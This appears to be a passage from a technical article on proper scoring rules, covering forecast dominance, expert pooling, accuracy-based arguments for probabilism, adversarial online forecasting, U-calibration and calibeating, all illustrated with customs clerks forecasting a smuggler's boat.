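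If you plot each coherent forecast as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the possible cases, the jump leaves a gap in the lower edge of the region that these points span, and the incoherent forecasts lie just above the gap. For rules with finite losses, Pruss proves that the theorem holds exactly when the lower edge has no such gaps. The theorem also holds for some discontinuous rules, such as a continuous rule with a large penalty, even an infinite one, added whenever an outcome occurs that the forecast gave probability 0.

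### Infinitely many forecasts

With infinitely many events, de Finetti's two definitions are no longer equivalent. He allowed probabilities that add up correctly for any finite set of exclusive events but not for infinitely many. For example, someone could believe that a whole number will be drawn while giving each number probability 0. If she then sells a ticket on every number at a price of 0, she is certain to pay out 1.

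*Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) nevertheless shows that no rival forecasts beat hers under the Brier rule. Her total loss is 1 whichever number comes up. A rival who gives number i the probability qᵢ loses 1 − 2qᵢ plus the sum of the squares of all the rival's probabilities if i is drawn. If that sum is infinite, the rival does worse. If it is finite, the qᵢ must shrink towards zero, so 2qᵢ is smaller than the sum for all but finitely many numbers, and the rival does worse if any of those is drawn.

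The result changes if she also makes *conditional* forecasts, which count only if some other event occurs. In one of their examples, the possible outcomes come in infinitely many pairs, each with a plain member and a starred one. The forecaster gives the starred member of pair j probability 2^−(j+1), so the starred members total 0.5. She gives each plain member probability 0, but the plain members together 0.5. Her forecast that the outcome will be starred is therefore 0.5, but her forecast conditional on any particular pair is 1.

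If the Brier rule scores both answers, she loses 0.25 when the result is starred and 1.25 when it is plain. Someone who answers 0.75 to both questions loses 0.125 and 1.125, which is 0.125 less whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues show that probabilities that add up over infinite sets avoid this problem.

### Pooling experts who disagree

A second kind of guaranteed improvement is possible when informants disagree, even if each one's forecasts are coherent. Suppose one informant puts the probability of a landing at 0.4, another puts it at 0.8, and the service trusts them equally and reports the average, 0.6. If the boat lands, the service's Brier loss is 0.16, and the informants' losses of 0.36 and 0.04 average 0.20. If it doesn't land, the service's loss is 0.36 and the informants' average is 0.40. Either way, the service's loss is 0.04 lower than the informants' average.

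For other rules, the right pool differs from the simple average. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match a pooling method to each strictly proper rule. The method averages the slopes of the Bayes risk at the experts' forecasts, using the experts' weights, and reports the forecast where the curve has that average slope. With more than two outcomes, it averages gradients. This works for the same reason that a single report beats a random one under a strictly proper rule. If the experts disagree, the average of their tangents lies above the curve. The tangent at the pooled forecast is parallel to that average, so it is lower by the same distance at both ends.

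That distance is the weighted average of the divergences d(p\*, pᵢ), where p\* is the pooled forecast and the pᵢ are the experts' forecasts. For the Brier rule it is the variance of the forecasts, here 0.2² = 0.04. No other report guarantees as large a gain over the experts, because any other report loses more than the pooled forecast in at least one case.

Under the logarithmic rule, the slope of the Bayes risk is minus the log-odds, so the matching method is to average the experts' log-odds. It turns 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.620, which beats the experts' average score by 0.092 whether or not the boat lands. Reporting 0.6 would also beat that average, but by 0.144 if the boat doesn't land and only 0.059 if it does. The choice of method can matter in practice, as in Neyman and Roughgarden's hypothetical example of a meteorologist whose three equally trusted models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and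 70% chance of hitting Miami. The matching pool is 35% under the Brier rule and about 31% under the logarithmic rule.

The gain is relative to the average expert, or equivalently to an expert picked at random. The best expert may do much better than the pool. If the boat lands, the informant who said 0.8 loses only 0.04, while the pool loses 0.16. The benchmark also depends on the weights. The pooled forecast's loss is convex in the weights, so a forecaster who faces many such events can learn good weights with standard methods.

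With three or more outcomes, there may be no forecast whose gradient equals the average gradient, though Neyman and Roughgarden show that there always is one for the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules. For other rules, they recommend the forecast p\* with the smallest average divergence d(p\*, pᵢ). The gradient method gives the same forecast whenever it works.

This guarantee may be a problem for sponsors who pay experts by a proper rule. Two informants on the same contract can agree to report 0.6 each instead of 0.4 and 0.8. Their combined loss falls by 0.08 whatever the smuggler does, and they can split the gain. Chun and Shachter had already shown that, for two outcomes, a sponsor who uses the same scoring rule for every expert can't prevent this.

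### Accuracy as a reason to be coherent

Philosophers use the dominance theorem to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability (*probabilism*). The older argument relied on bets like the bookmaker's, but a sceptic can reply that losing money is a practical failing rather than a defect in one's beliefs. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, replaced money with accuracy. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and a strong belief in something true is more accurate than a weak one. If some coherent set of beliefs is closer to the truth than yours in every possible world, you have a reason to give yours up, whatever you intend to do with them.

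In one of his examples, someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial. Her penalty is one dollar times the average of her Brier losses on the two, so she loses 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 would save her a penny in either case.

Joyce derived his result from conditions that he thought any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet, rather than assuming the Brier rule. Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that the reasoning for one condition is invalid, that another rests on a false premise, and that the argument fails without them. Later versions mostly start from strictly proper rules and get the result from the theorem, so the debate moves to why accuracy measures should be strictly proper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011),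 Joyce argued in 2009 that every coherent set of beliefs is the only rational response to some possible body of evidence, so a good measure shouldn't let someone who holds those beliefs regard a rival set as equally good. Alan Hájek criticised this argument and Pettigrew defended it.

Even if you accept the measure, the theorem doesn't identify the beliefs you should have. Every coherent list passes its test, including one that gives probability 0 to both the landing and the departure without any evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a harder case. You know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and you believe heads to degree 0.7 and tails to degree 0.6. Under the Brier rule, the coherent forecasts that beat yours whichever way the coin lands all put heads between about 0.526 and 0.570. The obvious correction, lowering your belief in tails to 0.3, isn't among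 them because it loses more than your present beliefs if the coin lands tails. That correction has the lowest expected loss, but calculating this requires the known chance, which the theorem doesn't use.

The replacement also depends on the measure of accuracy. Aaron Bronfman objected that, if several measures are legitimate, each may recommend a different replacement that does badly under the others. For the clerks, the best replacement under the logarithmic rule, 0.828 for both events, has a Brier loss of 1.372 if the boat stays in harbour, which is worse than their original 1.205. No coherent pair beats the clerks' forecasts in all three cases under every strictly proper rule. But if the clerks swap their numbers, giving the landing 0.55 and the departure 0.95, and any one strictly proper rule is applied to both events, the total loss is unchanged when both happen or neither does, and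 it falls when the boat leaves without landing. So in this case at least, uncertainty about the measure doesn't justify keeping the original forecasts.

Other objections concern how the losses are added up. Ben Levinstein points out that the importance of being right about an event can depend on the outcome. If the weights on the events vary in this way, the total is no longer strictly proper and the argument fails. Jennifer Carr asks what happens when people can choose which questions to have opinions about. Beliefs of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial have a total Brier loss of 0.5, which a person could halve by having no opinion about the denial. Using the average loss instead of the total doesn't help, because someone whose only belief is full confidence in a tautology then has a perfect score.

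The theorem also assumes that changing the forecast doesn't change what happens, because it compares two forecasts in the same case. If the smuggler reads the forecasts first, he might land when the clerks post 0.95 and 0.55, giving them a loss of 0.205, but stay in harbour when they post 0.75 and 0.75, giving them a loss of 1.125.

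## Forecasting a sequence that an adversary chooses

Suppose the customs service posts a forecast every night for a season. The smuggler knows its method and all its past forecasts, but he has to decide whether to sail before he sees tonight's. The service can't guarantee a small total loss, because he could decide by tossing a coin every night, and then no forecaster would do well. But it can guarantee a total loss only a little larger than that of some rival method. The simplest rival method is to post the same probability every night. Because the scoring rule is proper, the best probability to post is the fraction of nights on which the smuggler sailed.

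### The best fixed forecast

Suppose the boat lands on 3 nights out of 10. A forecaster who posts q every night has a total loss of

3·ℓ(q, 1) + 7·ℓ(q, 0) = 10 × [0.3·ℓ(q, 1) + 0.7·ℓ(q, 0)]

The bracket is the expected loss of reporting q when the event has probability 0.3. Under a proper rule, q = 0.3 minimizes it. Likewise, over any number of nights T, if f is the fraction of nights with a landing, the best fixed forecast in hindsight is f, and its total loss is T·L(f), where L is the Bayes risk.

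This argument does not assume that the landings were random. A fixed forecast's total score depends only on how often each outcome occurred, so the frequencies take the place of the probabilities in the definition of properness. With more than two outcomes, the best fixed forecast is the list of observed frequencies. Brier noticed this about his own score in 1950, but it holds for every proper rule. Under an improper rule, a different forecast can be best. Under absolute loss, for example, posting 0 on all ten nights would lose 3, while posting the observed frequency of 0.3 would lose 4.2.

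A forecaster's *regret* is her total loss minus T·L(f). It can be negative if she forecasts well on individual nights. If it grows more slowly than T, her average loss per night ends up no worse than that of the best fixed forecast. This standard can be weak. If the smuggler sails on half the nights, the best fixed forecast has a Brier loss of 0.25 every night.

### Forecasting the running frequency

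The service can't know f in advance, but it can post the frequency of landings so far, starting from 0.5. Here is how this method scores under the yes/no Brier rule if the boat lands on the first, third and fourth nights.

| Night | Forecast | Outcome | Loss | Loss ÷ night number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
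| 4 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | 1.611 | 0.861 |

The best fixed forecast is 0.75, which loses 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75. The regret is therefore 0.861. This equals the total of the last column because the regret rises by (y − q)²/t on night t, where y is the outcome and q is the running frequency before that night's outcome. The forecaster loses (y − q)² that night, while the total loss of the best fixed forecast rises by (1 − 1/t)·(y − q)², by the usual formula for updating a variance.

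No loss exceeds 1, so the regret after T nights is at most 0.25 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is less than 0.25 + ln T. After 10,000 nights it is at most 9.5, or less than a thousandth per night. The bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by a smuggler who reads each forecast before deciding whether to sail.

In *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026) generalise the updating formula to every proper rule by replacing the squared distance with the rule's divergence. For the general Brier rule, they bound the regret of the running frequency by 4(1 + ln T), regardless of the number of outcomes.

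Other smooth rules also give logarithmic regret, by a less exact argument. Suppose a forecaster could include each night's outcome in the frequency before posting it. Her total loss would never exceed that of the best fixed forecast, by induction. If this is true after T − 1 nights, her loss on those nights is at most what the frequency after night T would have lost on them, and on night T she posts exactly that frequency. A forecaster who can't see the outcome in advance is one observation behind her, and on night t one observation moves the frequency by at most 1/t. If the loss changes by at most G times the change in the forecast, the gap between the two forecasters' total losses is at most about G·ln T. For rules with losses between −1 and 1 and any number of outcomes, Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) give the bound 2 + 2G·ln T in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*. They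 also prove that no method can guarantee slower than logarithmic growth under the Brier rule.

The logarithmic rule isn't smooth in this sense. After a landing on the first night, the running frequency is 1, so the loss is infinite if the boat stays in harbour on the second. Counting one imaginary night of each outcome prevents this by making the forecast (landings + 1)/(nights + 2). On the four nights above, the service would forecast 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 0.6, for a total logarithmic loss of 2.996, against 2.249 for a fixed forecast of 0.75. With two outcomes, this method's regret under the logarithmic rule never exceeds ln(T + 1).

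Fichtl and colleagues analyse the method for any number of outcomes. The method posts the forecast that would have scored best on the past nights plus the imaginary ones, and by the hindsight argument this forecast is the same for every proper rule. So a single sequence of forecasts has logarithmic regret under the logarithmic rule, the Brier rule and a family of rules in between. With K outcomes, the part of the regret that grows with time is of order K·ln T for the logarithmic rule and ln T for the Brier rule.

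### Treating the adversary as a random process

These bounds apply to one method. To find the best guarantee that any method could give, *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaces the adversary with a random process. For a proper rule, the argument starts at the last night and works backwards.

1. On the last night, let the smuggler choose a probability of sailing instead of a definite action. He gains nothing by this, because the best probability for him is always 0 or 1 once the forecast is fixed.
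2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, he can announce this probability before the service forecasts, and the outcome of perfect play on both sides stays the same.
3. **Properness enters here.** A forecaster who knows the probability p can do no better than report it, so she expects to lose L(p).
4. Repeat the argument for the night before, and so on back to the first night.

In the resulting game, the smuggler picks a random process, which gives a probability p_t of landing on night t for each possible history. The service replies truthfully every night. The smallest regret it can guarantee is the largest value, over all such processes, of

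E[L(p₁) + L(p₂) + … + L(p_T)] − T·E[L(f)]

where E is the average over the random process. The first part is the Bayes risk of the individual nights and the second is the Bayes risk of the final frequency. Since L is concave, the second part tends to be smaller when f strays from the nightly probabilities by chance.

With two nights and the Brier rule, the smuggler's best process is to toss a fair coin on the first night and then repeat his first action with probability 0.75. The nightly Bayes risks are 0.25 and 0.1875, which total 0.4375. The best fixed forecast loses 0.5 in the quarter of cases where the two actions differ and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.125. The difference is 0.3125. The service can hold its regret to that figure by posting 0.5 on the first night, then 0.75 after a landing or 0.25 otherwise. If it posted the running frequency instead, its second forecast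 would be 1 or 0 and its regret could reach 0.75.

The theorem requires the possible forecasts to form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the loss to be continuous, bounded and convex in the forecast. The Brier rule meets these conditions. If the loss isn't convex, the result still holds when the forecaster can choose at random. Threshold rules are discontinuous in the forecast, but you can apply the theorem to the user's choice instead, because her expected loss is linear in the probability that she acts. The logarithmic loss is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The argument also proves only that a good forecasting method exists, without constructing one.

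The formula explains why regret grows at different rates under different rules. Suppose the smuggler tosses a fair coin every night. Under the Brier rule, the gap between the Bayes risks is 0.25 however long the season lasts. To force logarithmic regret, he needs to bias the coin slightly towards whichever outcome is ahead and adjust the bias as the season goes on. Abernethy and colleagues show that such a process forces a regret close to a quarter of ln T − ln ln T.

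Under the threshold rule for 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5 for each wrong action, a fair coin is enough to force regret of order √T. No forecaster can expect to lose less than 0.25 a night, but the better of "always act" and "never act" in hindsight loses on average about 0.2·√T less than that in total, which is 20 over 10,000 nights. The gap arises because the Bayes risk has a corner at 0.5 and f almost always lands on one side of it. More generally, Abernethy and colleagues prove logarithmic regret when the slope of the Bayes risk changes gradually, and regret of at least order √T when the curve has a corner.

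### A good Brier record can fail a user

Using the running frequency as the forecast can lead to regret far above √T under a threshold rule. Suppose the boat lands on every odd night and stays away on every even one. Before each odd night the running frequency is exactly 0.5, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 does nothing, and the boat lands. Before each even night the frequency is slightly above 0.5, so she acts, and the boat stays away. She is wrong every night and loses T/2. She would have lost T/4 by never acting, so her regret is T/4. Over 100 nights her regret is 25, while the regret of the same forecasts under the Brier rule is only 1.8.

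Luo and colleagues use this sequence to show that the running frequency doesn't guarantee low regret under every proper rule. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that no deterministic method can guarantee low regret to every user, because the smuggler can compute each night's forecast and do the opposite of what the user expects. The user then loses T/2, while the better of her two fixed actions loses at most T/4.

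The Brier regret stays small because the forecasts stay close to 0.5, the best fixed forecast, and forecasts of 0.500 and 0.505 get nearly the same Brier score. But a user whose threshold lies between those two forecasts acts on one and not the other. On other sequences the running frequency works well for all users. If the boat lands every night in the first half of the season and never in the second, the frequency stays at 1 and then falls slowly to 0.5. A user with a threshold of 0.8 goes on acting for an eighth of the season after the landings stop, and loses 0.8 on each false alarm. Her total loss is 0.1·T, exactly what she would have lost by never acting.

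Using a different scoring rule would not make the test safer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper rule there is another, and a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, with negligible regret under the first rule and regret proportional to T under the second. A forecaster who beats the best fixed forecast under the Brier rule can still harm someone, as the bold forecaster who was right 80% of the time harmed a user with a threshold of 0.1.

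### Forecasting for every user at once

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore judge a sequence of forecasts by its largest regret under any proper rule with losses between −1 and 1, which they call the *U-calibration error*. Since every decision problem defines a proper rule, a forecaster with a small U-calibration error serves every user with bounded stakes nearly as well as the observed frequency would have. With two outcomes, checking the V-shaped versions of the threshold rules is enough to bound this error, because the largest regret among them is at least half the U-calibration error.

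A forecaster can achieve a small error by being calibrated, meaning that events she gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. But calibration is harder to achieve than a small error, and she doesn't need it. In the season that began with a long run of landings, every user's regret was close to zero, although during the second half the service posted probabilities above 0.5 for landings that never happened.

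Their method for two outcomes, ForecastHedge, builds on a standard algorithm for choosing between actions, called Hedge. Someone who uses Hedge picks each action at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. Over T nights her expected regret is of order √T. The difficulty is that each user would have to run Hedge on her own payoffs, and the service doesn't know them. ForecastHedge gets around this by drawing a random forecast whose distribution is

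P(forecast ≤ v) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), where x = (t − 1)·(v − f)/√T

for v below 1, where f is now the frequency over the t − 1 nights so far. A user with threshold v who simply trusts the forecast will then act with exactly the probability that Hedge would have given her. This holds for all thresholds at once, so one number each night runs Hedge for everybody. Under the worst bounded rule, the expected regret is of order √T, which is also the best possible order for a user whose payoffs the service knows.

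The forecasts are extremely noisy at first, which is a drawback for users who want precise probabilities. If the season has 10,000 nights and the boat has landed on 60 of the first 100, the service posts 0 with probability 0.23 and 1 with probability 0.31. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if the smuggler never sails, ForecastHedge posts 1 with probability at least 0.119 on each of the first √T nights after the first. Its Brier regret over 10,000 nights is therefore nearly 12 or more, while forecasting the running frequency gives a loss of 0.25 on the first night and none afterwards.

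### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, the service can't protect users by treating each outcome separately. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a sequence of forecasts for three outcomes that is perfectly calibrated for each outcome taken alone. In one ninth of the rounds, the forecast is 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the second outcome occurs every time. In the other rounds, the first outcome occurs whenever the forecast gives it 2/3, and the second outcome never occurs when the forecast gives it 1/3, so the errors cancel when each outcome is checked separately. But a user whose best action depends on the whole forecast chooses wrongly throughout that ninth of the rounds, and her regret is proportional to T.

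Their remedy is to add a random number of imaginary occurrences, between 0 and √T, to the count of each outcome every night and post the resulting frequencies as the forecast. For any list of counts, the frequencies are the best single forecast under every proper rule, so the method doesn't depend on which rule the user has. For K outcomes, the expected regret under any bounded rule is of order K·√T.

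Luo and colleagues improved this to 4·√(KT) by drawing the imaginary counts from a geometric distribution, which makes small numbers more likely. They also constructed a proper rule under which every method has regret of order √(KT) on some sequence, so only the constant could improve. But Frongillo and colleagues report that both methods have the same weakness as ForecastHedge. The imaginary counts needed to protect threshold users are so large that they outweigh the real ones for about the first √T nights.

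Frongillo and colleagues avoid the problem by adding noise to the forecast rather than to the counts, and by shrinking the noise as evidence accumulates. With two outcomes, they add a random error to the running frequency, with variance about 1/t on night t, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. A mean-zero error raises the expected Brier loss by exactly its variance, and the variances sum to about ln T. The Brier regret therefore stays logarithmic, while the noise is still large enough to hide which side of any threshold the forecast will fall on. With K outcomes, the method guarantees regret of at most roughly K^(5/4)·√T for every bounded rule, more than the best possible √(KT).

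### Drawing the forecast from past counts

Dewasurendra (2026) closes that gap with a simpler method in *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration*. The method draws each forecast from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, using the past counts as its parameters.

1. On the first night, give each of the K outcomes probability 1/K.
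2. On each later night, give every past night a fresh random weight, drawn independently from an exponential distribution.
3. Post, for each outcome, its share of the total weight. An outcome that has never occurred gets 0.
4. Record what happens and start again the next night.

The method has no parameters to set, and the service doesn't have to know how long the season will be. After three landings in four nights, the forecast averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.19, and it exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.875. After 300 landings in 400 nights, it still averages 0.75, but the standard deviation is only 0.02.

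The proof compares the service with an imaginary cheat who adds tonight's outcome to the counts before drawing her forecast. Let F(c) be the average Bayes risk of a forecast drawn with counts c. Dewasurendra proves that if outcome j occurs and the counts c, which include it, add up to t, the cheat's expected loss is

t·F(c) − (t − 1)·F(c without that occurrence of j)

Suppose you use the Brier rule and the boat has landed on three of four nights, including the fourth. The average Bayes risk is 0.15 for counts of 3 and 1, and 1/6 for counts of 2 and 1. The formula gives 4 × 0.15 − 3 × 1/6 = 0.1, which is the average of (1 − q)² when you draw q with counts of 3 and 1. The identity holds for every bounded proper rule, including those whose Bayes risk has corners.

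When the cheat's losses are summed over the season, each night's second term cancels the previous night's first term, leaving only T·F(final counts). The forecasts drawn with those counts average f, and L is concave, so this total is at most T·L(f) and the cheat has no regret.

The service's forecasts come from counts that are one short of hers. If outcome j has already occurred m times, one more occurrence changes the distribution so little that the two forecasters' expected losses differ by at most 1/√m. Summing this over the occurrences of an outcome that happens N times gives at most 2·√N. Summing over all outcomes, with an allowance for each outcome's first appearance, gives at most 4·√(KT).

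Smooth rules have a better regret bound. On night t, the forecast's mean equals the running frequency, and its mean squared distance from that frequency is at most 1/t, so the noise adds only order 1/t to the running frequency's expected loss. The regret is at most (5/2)·β·(1 + ln T), where β measures how sharply the loss can curve as the forecast changes. For the yes/no Brier rule, β is 1.

The following table applies these results to 10,000 nights on which the boat lands every other night, starting with the first.

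| Method | Regret of a user with threshold 0.5 | Brier regret |
|---|---|---|
| Running frequency | 2,500 | 2.9 |
| Dirichlet forecasts (expected) | 20 | 5.0 |
| Dirichlet guarantee for any sequence | 141 | 25.5 |

The threshold rule's losses vary by only 0.5, a quarter of the range that the general bound allows, so its guarantee is a quarter of 4·√20,000, or about 141. The user's expected regret of 20 is about what anyone would have if the outcomes were fair coin flips. The randomness raises the Brier regret by about 2 but lowers the user's regret by nearly 2,500.

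These guarantees hold even if the smuggler reacts to all past forecasts, but not if he sees tonight's draw before he decides.

### The worst rule's expected regret and the expected worst regret

Under the Dirichlet bound, each bounded rule has an expected regret of at most 4·√(KT), but the expected value of the worst regret across rules can be higher. Suppose the service's random draws leave either the fisherman or the navy captain with a regret of 100 over the season, with equal chance, and the other with none. Each has an expected regret of 50, so the worst rule's expected regret is 50. But one of them has a regret of 100 every season, so the expected worst regret is 100.

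The first figure matters to a user who decides in advance whether to rely on the service. The second, which is never smaller, matters to an auditor who waits until the end of the season and then looks for the user with the biggest complaint. Researchers call the first figure the *pseudo-U-calibration error*, and Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that the two are interchangeable for most practical purposes.

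With two outcomes, ForecastHedge keeps even the expected worst regret to order √T. The proof requires the outcomes to be fixed in advance, so that the nightly draws are independent. It also uses the fact that each night's charges, apart from a non-random part, rise or fall steadily as the user's threshold moves, so if the total is close to its average at a modest number of thresholds, it is close at all of them. With more than two outcomes, users can't be ordered this way, and the known bounds are weaker. Luo and colleagues show that their method's expected worst regret is at most 2 + 4·√(KT) + √(2T·ln(TN)) if the outcomes are fixed in advance and the auditor must choose from a list of N rules. For two outcomes, 10,000 nights and 1,000 rules, this is about 1,135, compared with 566 for a single rule. Dewasurendra claims only the weaker kind of guarantee for the Dirichlet method when the auditor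 can pick from all bounded rules.

### Competing with more than a fixed number

All these results compare the service with someone who posts the same number every night. If the smuggler sails only when there is no moon, and half the nights are moonless, the best fixed forecast is 0.5, and a service that ignored the moon could have no regret. The service can correct this by keeping two running frequencies, one for moonless nights and one for the rest. Each has a Brier regret of at most 0.25 + ln T against the best fixed number for its own kind of night. But every further clue, such as the tide, the wind or the day of the week, multiplies the number of categories, and most would soon contain only a night or two.

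One alternative is *defensive forecasting*, in which the forecaster chooses each forecast so that certain tests can't accumulate evidence against her. *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction* (Vovk, 2018) uses it to compete with a large class of strategies that may depend on clues and past outcomes. Under a given strictly proper rule, the total loss of any rival in the class is guaranteed to equal the forecaster's own total loss plus the sum of the divergences d(her forecast, rival's forecast), with an error of at most a constant times √T. The constant is larger for rivals whose forecasts are more erratic functions of the clues. So a rival can match her total loss only by making nearly the same forecasts. By the definition of divergence, the same equation would hold on average if the outcomes followed her probabilities.

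Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, apply the idea to machine learning. Their rivals are weighted sums of many simple predictors, each of which might look at a single clue. Let p be the service's forecast on a given night, g the rival's forecast and y the outcome. Then the service's excess Brier loss that night is

(y − p)² − (y − g)² = 2(y − p)·g − 2(y − p)·p − (g − p)²

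The last term can only help the service. So over the season, the service will do nearly as well as every rival if its errors, y − p, are almost uncorrelated with every simple predictor and with its own forecasts.

To keep the correlations small, the algorithm combines the tests into a single score s(p), which depends on the forecast p. The evidence against the service changes by s(p)·(y − p) each night. The service looks for a forecast where s(p) is zero. It posts 1 if s(p) is positive for every forecast, and 0 if s(p) is negative for every forecast. With any of these choices, the evidence can't grow that night, whichever outcome the smuggler chooses. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights on the tests. The service's average Brier loss exceeds the best rival's by at most an amount of order 1/√T, and this bound grows in proportion to the total size of the weights in the rival's sum.

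The same forecasts have a second guarantee, for cases where no weighted sum is accurate. Suppose that for every weighting of the nights that doesn't put nearly all the weight on a few, some simple predictor beats guessing by a margin γ. Then the service's average error, |y − p|, falls below ε after roughly 1/(γ²ε) nights. If the error stays high, the nights on which the service did badly form a weighting on which no simple predictor beats guessing by a worthwhile margin. The service can use that weighting to see where its predictors are failing.

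Noarov and Roth tested the method on four real sequences of yes/no events. They compared it with earlier algorithms that each maintain a hundred simple learners, and with a combination of all of them. Their method, which maintains one learner, had the lowest Brier loss on the electricity and room occupancy data and came close to the best on the other two sequences. The earlier algorithms took 20 to 66 times as long per forecast.

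## Calibration against an adversary

A forecaster can have low regret against every fixed forecast even when a user could clearly have done better by reinterpreting the forecasts. When the boat landed every night for the first half of the season and never again, the user with a threshold of 0.8 who relied on the running frequency did no worse than if she had never acted. But she would have lost only 1 in the whole season if she had treated every forecast below 1 as a 0.

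*Calibration* rules out such complaints because it requires the boat to land on a fraction q of the nights when the forecast is q.

### Splitting a score into two parts

Suppose four clerks forecast whether the boat will land on each of the same ten nights, and it lands on one of the first five and four of the last five. The table splits each clerk's average yes/no Brier loss into a *calibration part* and a *refinement part*.

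| Clerk | First five nights | Last five nights | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Dan | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Cleo says 0.1 on nights when the boat lands 20% of the time and 0.9 on nights when it lands 80% of the time. Both forecasts miss by 0.1, so her calibration part is 0.1² = 0.01. Her refinement part is the loss she would still have if she posted the correct frequencies, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a night. This part depends on how she sorts the nights into groups, but not on the numbers she gives them. Dan sorts the nights exactly as Ben does but has his labels the wrong way round.

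The same split works for every proper rule. Suppose a clerk posts q on n nights and the boat lands on a fraction f of them. Her total loss on those nights is

n·[f·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − f)·ℓ(q, 0)] = n·[L(f) + d(f, q)]

The left-hand bracket has the form of an expected loss, with the frequency f in place of the probability, so it splits into Bayes risk and divergence as before. Summing over all the numbers she posts and dividing by the number of nights gives the calibration part, which is the average of d(f, q), plus the refinement part, which is the average of L(f). The landings need not be random for this to hold. Fichtl and colleagues credit DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with the split for yes/no events and Bröcker (2009) with the general version.

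### What the calibration part costs a user

Suppose the clerk is scored by the losses of a user who acts on her forecasts. The divergence d(f, q) is the user's average extra loss per night from acting on q instead of f when the boat lands with frequency f. Because the rule is proper, no substitute for q would have given the user a smaller average loss than f. The calibration part of the score times the number of nights is therefore the user's *swap regret*, the total loss the user would have avoided by replacing each forecast value with its best substitute in hindsight.

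For example, a user with a threshold of 0.85 acts on the five nights when Cleo says 0.9. One of them is a false alarm, which costs 0.85. If the user had stayed at home, the four misses would have cost 4 × 0.15 = 0.60. The user's swap regret is therefore 0.25, or five times the distance between 0.80 and 0.85. A user with a threshold of 0.5 has no swap regret, because Cleo's overconfidence never changes that user's decision.

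Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, point out that this is stricter than the usual definition of swap regret, which only lets the user replace one action with another. Suppose a clerk posts 0.7 on ten nights with 2 landings, and 0.9 on thirty nights with 27. A user with a threshold of 0.5 acts on all forty nights, and the boat lands on 29 of them. Replacing "act" with "don't act" throughout would hurt her, so she has no swap regret in the usual sense. But she would have saved 3 by staying home on the 0.7 nights, and the calibration part includes this saving.

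### From the Brier rule to every bounded rule

Each user's costs define a different proper rule, with its own calibration part. A forecaster who doesn't know her users can't check them all, but Foster and Hart prove that she only needs to check the Brier rule. For any bounded proper rule,

calibration part under the rule ≤ M·√K

where K is the calibration part under the general Brier rule (twice the yes/no figure). To find M, list the losses that a forecast would receive under each outcome, and do the same for a second forecast. M is the largest distance between two such lists.

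You can derive the inequality in four steps.

1. A proper rule has no negative divergences, so d(f, q) is at most d(f, q) + d(q, f).
2. In that sum the Bayes risks cancel, and what remains is (f − q)·(losses of q − losses of f).
3. This is at most M times the distance between f and q.
4. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which is √K.

If K shrinks to zero, so does the swap regret per night of every user with bounded stakes. The converse also holds, because the Brier rule is itself bounded.

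The square root matters in practice. Suppose the service posts 0.51 every night and the boat lands on 49% of nights. The yes/no Brier calibration part is only 0.0004, but a user who acts at a threshold of 0.5 loses an extra 0.01 a night, 25 times as much. If the rule's losses change gradually with the forecast, the bound is proportional to K itself, not its square root. The result fails for the logarithmic rule, which is unbounded. If the boat lands on one in a thousand of the nights when the service posts 0, the Brier calibration part is tiny but the logarithmic one is infinite.

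### Beating a forecaster by her own calibration part

Ada is perfectly calibrated but knows only how often the boat comes. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that the full Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, and ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. To *calibeat* a forecaster is to achieve an average loss no larger than the refinement part of her score, and so to beat her by at least the calibration part.

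Under the Brier rule, a clerk can do this easily by replacing each number the other clerk posts with the frequency of landings on past nights when the other clerk posted that number. This is the same method as keeping separate running frequencies for moonless nights and the rest, but with the other clerk's forecast as the clue. Suppose Dan continues for 1,000 nights, posting each of his two forecasts on half of them, and his forecasts stay exactly as miscalibrated as before. His Brier loss is 0.52. By the bound on running frequencies, a clerk who corrects him this way has a loss of at most 0.173, even though she never knows a night's outcome in advance.

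The same method calibeats under every proper rule whose losses change gradually with the forecast. It fails for some users who act when the forecast crosses a threshold, as the running frequency does when the boat lands every other night.

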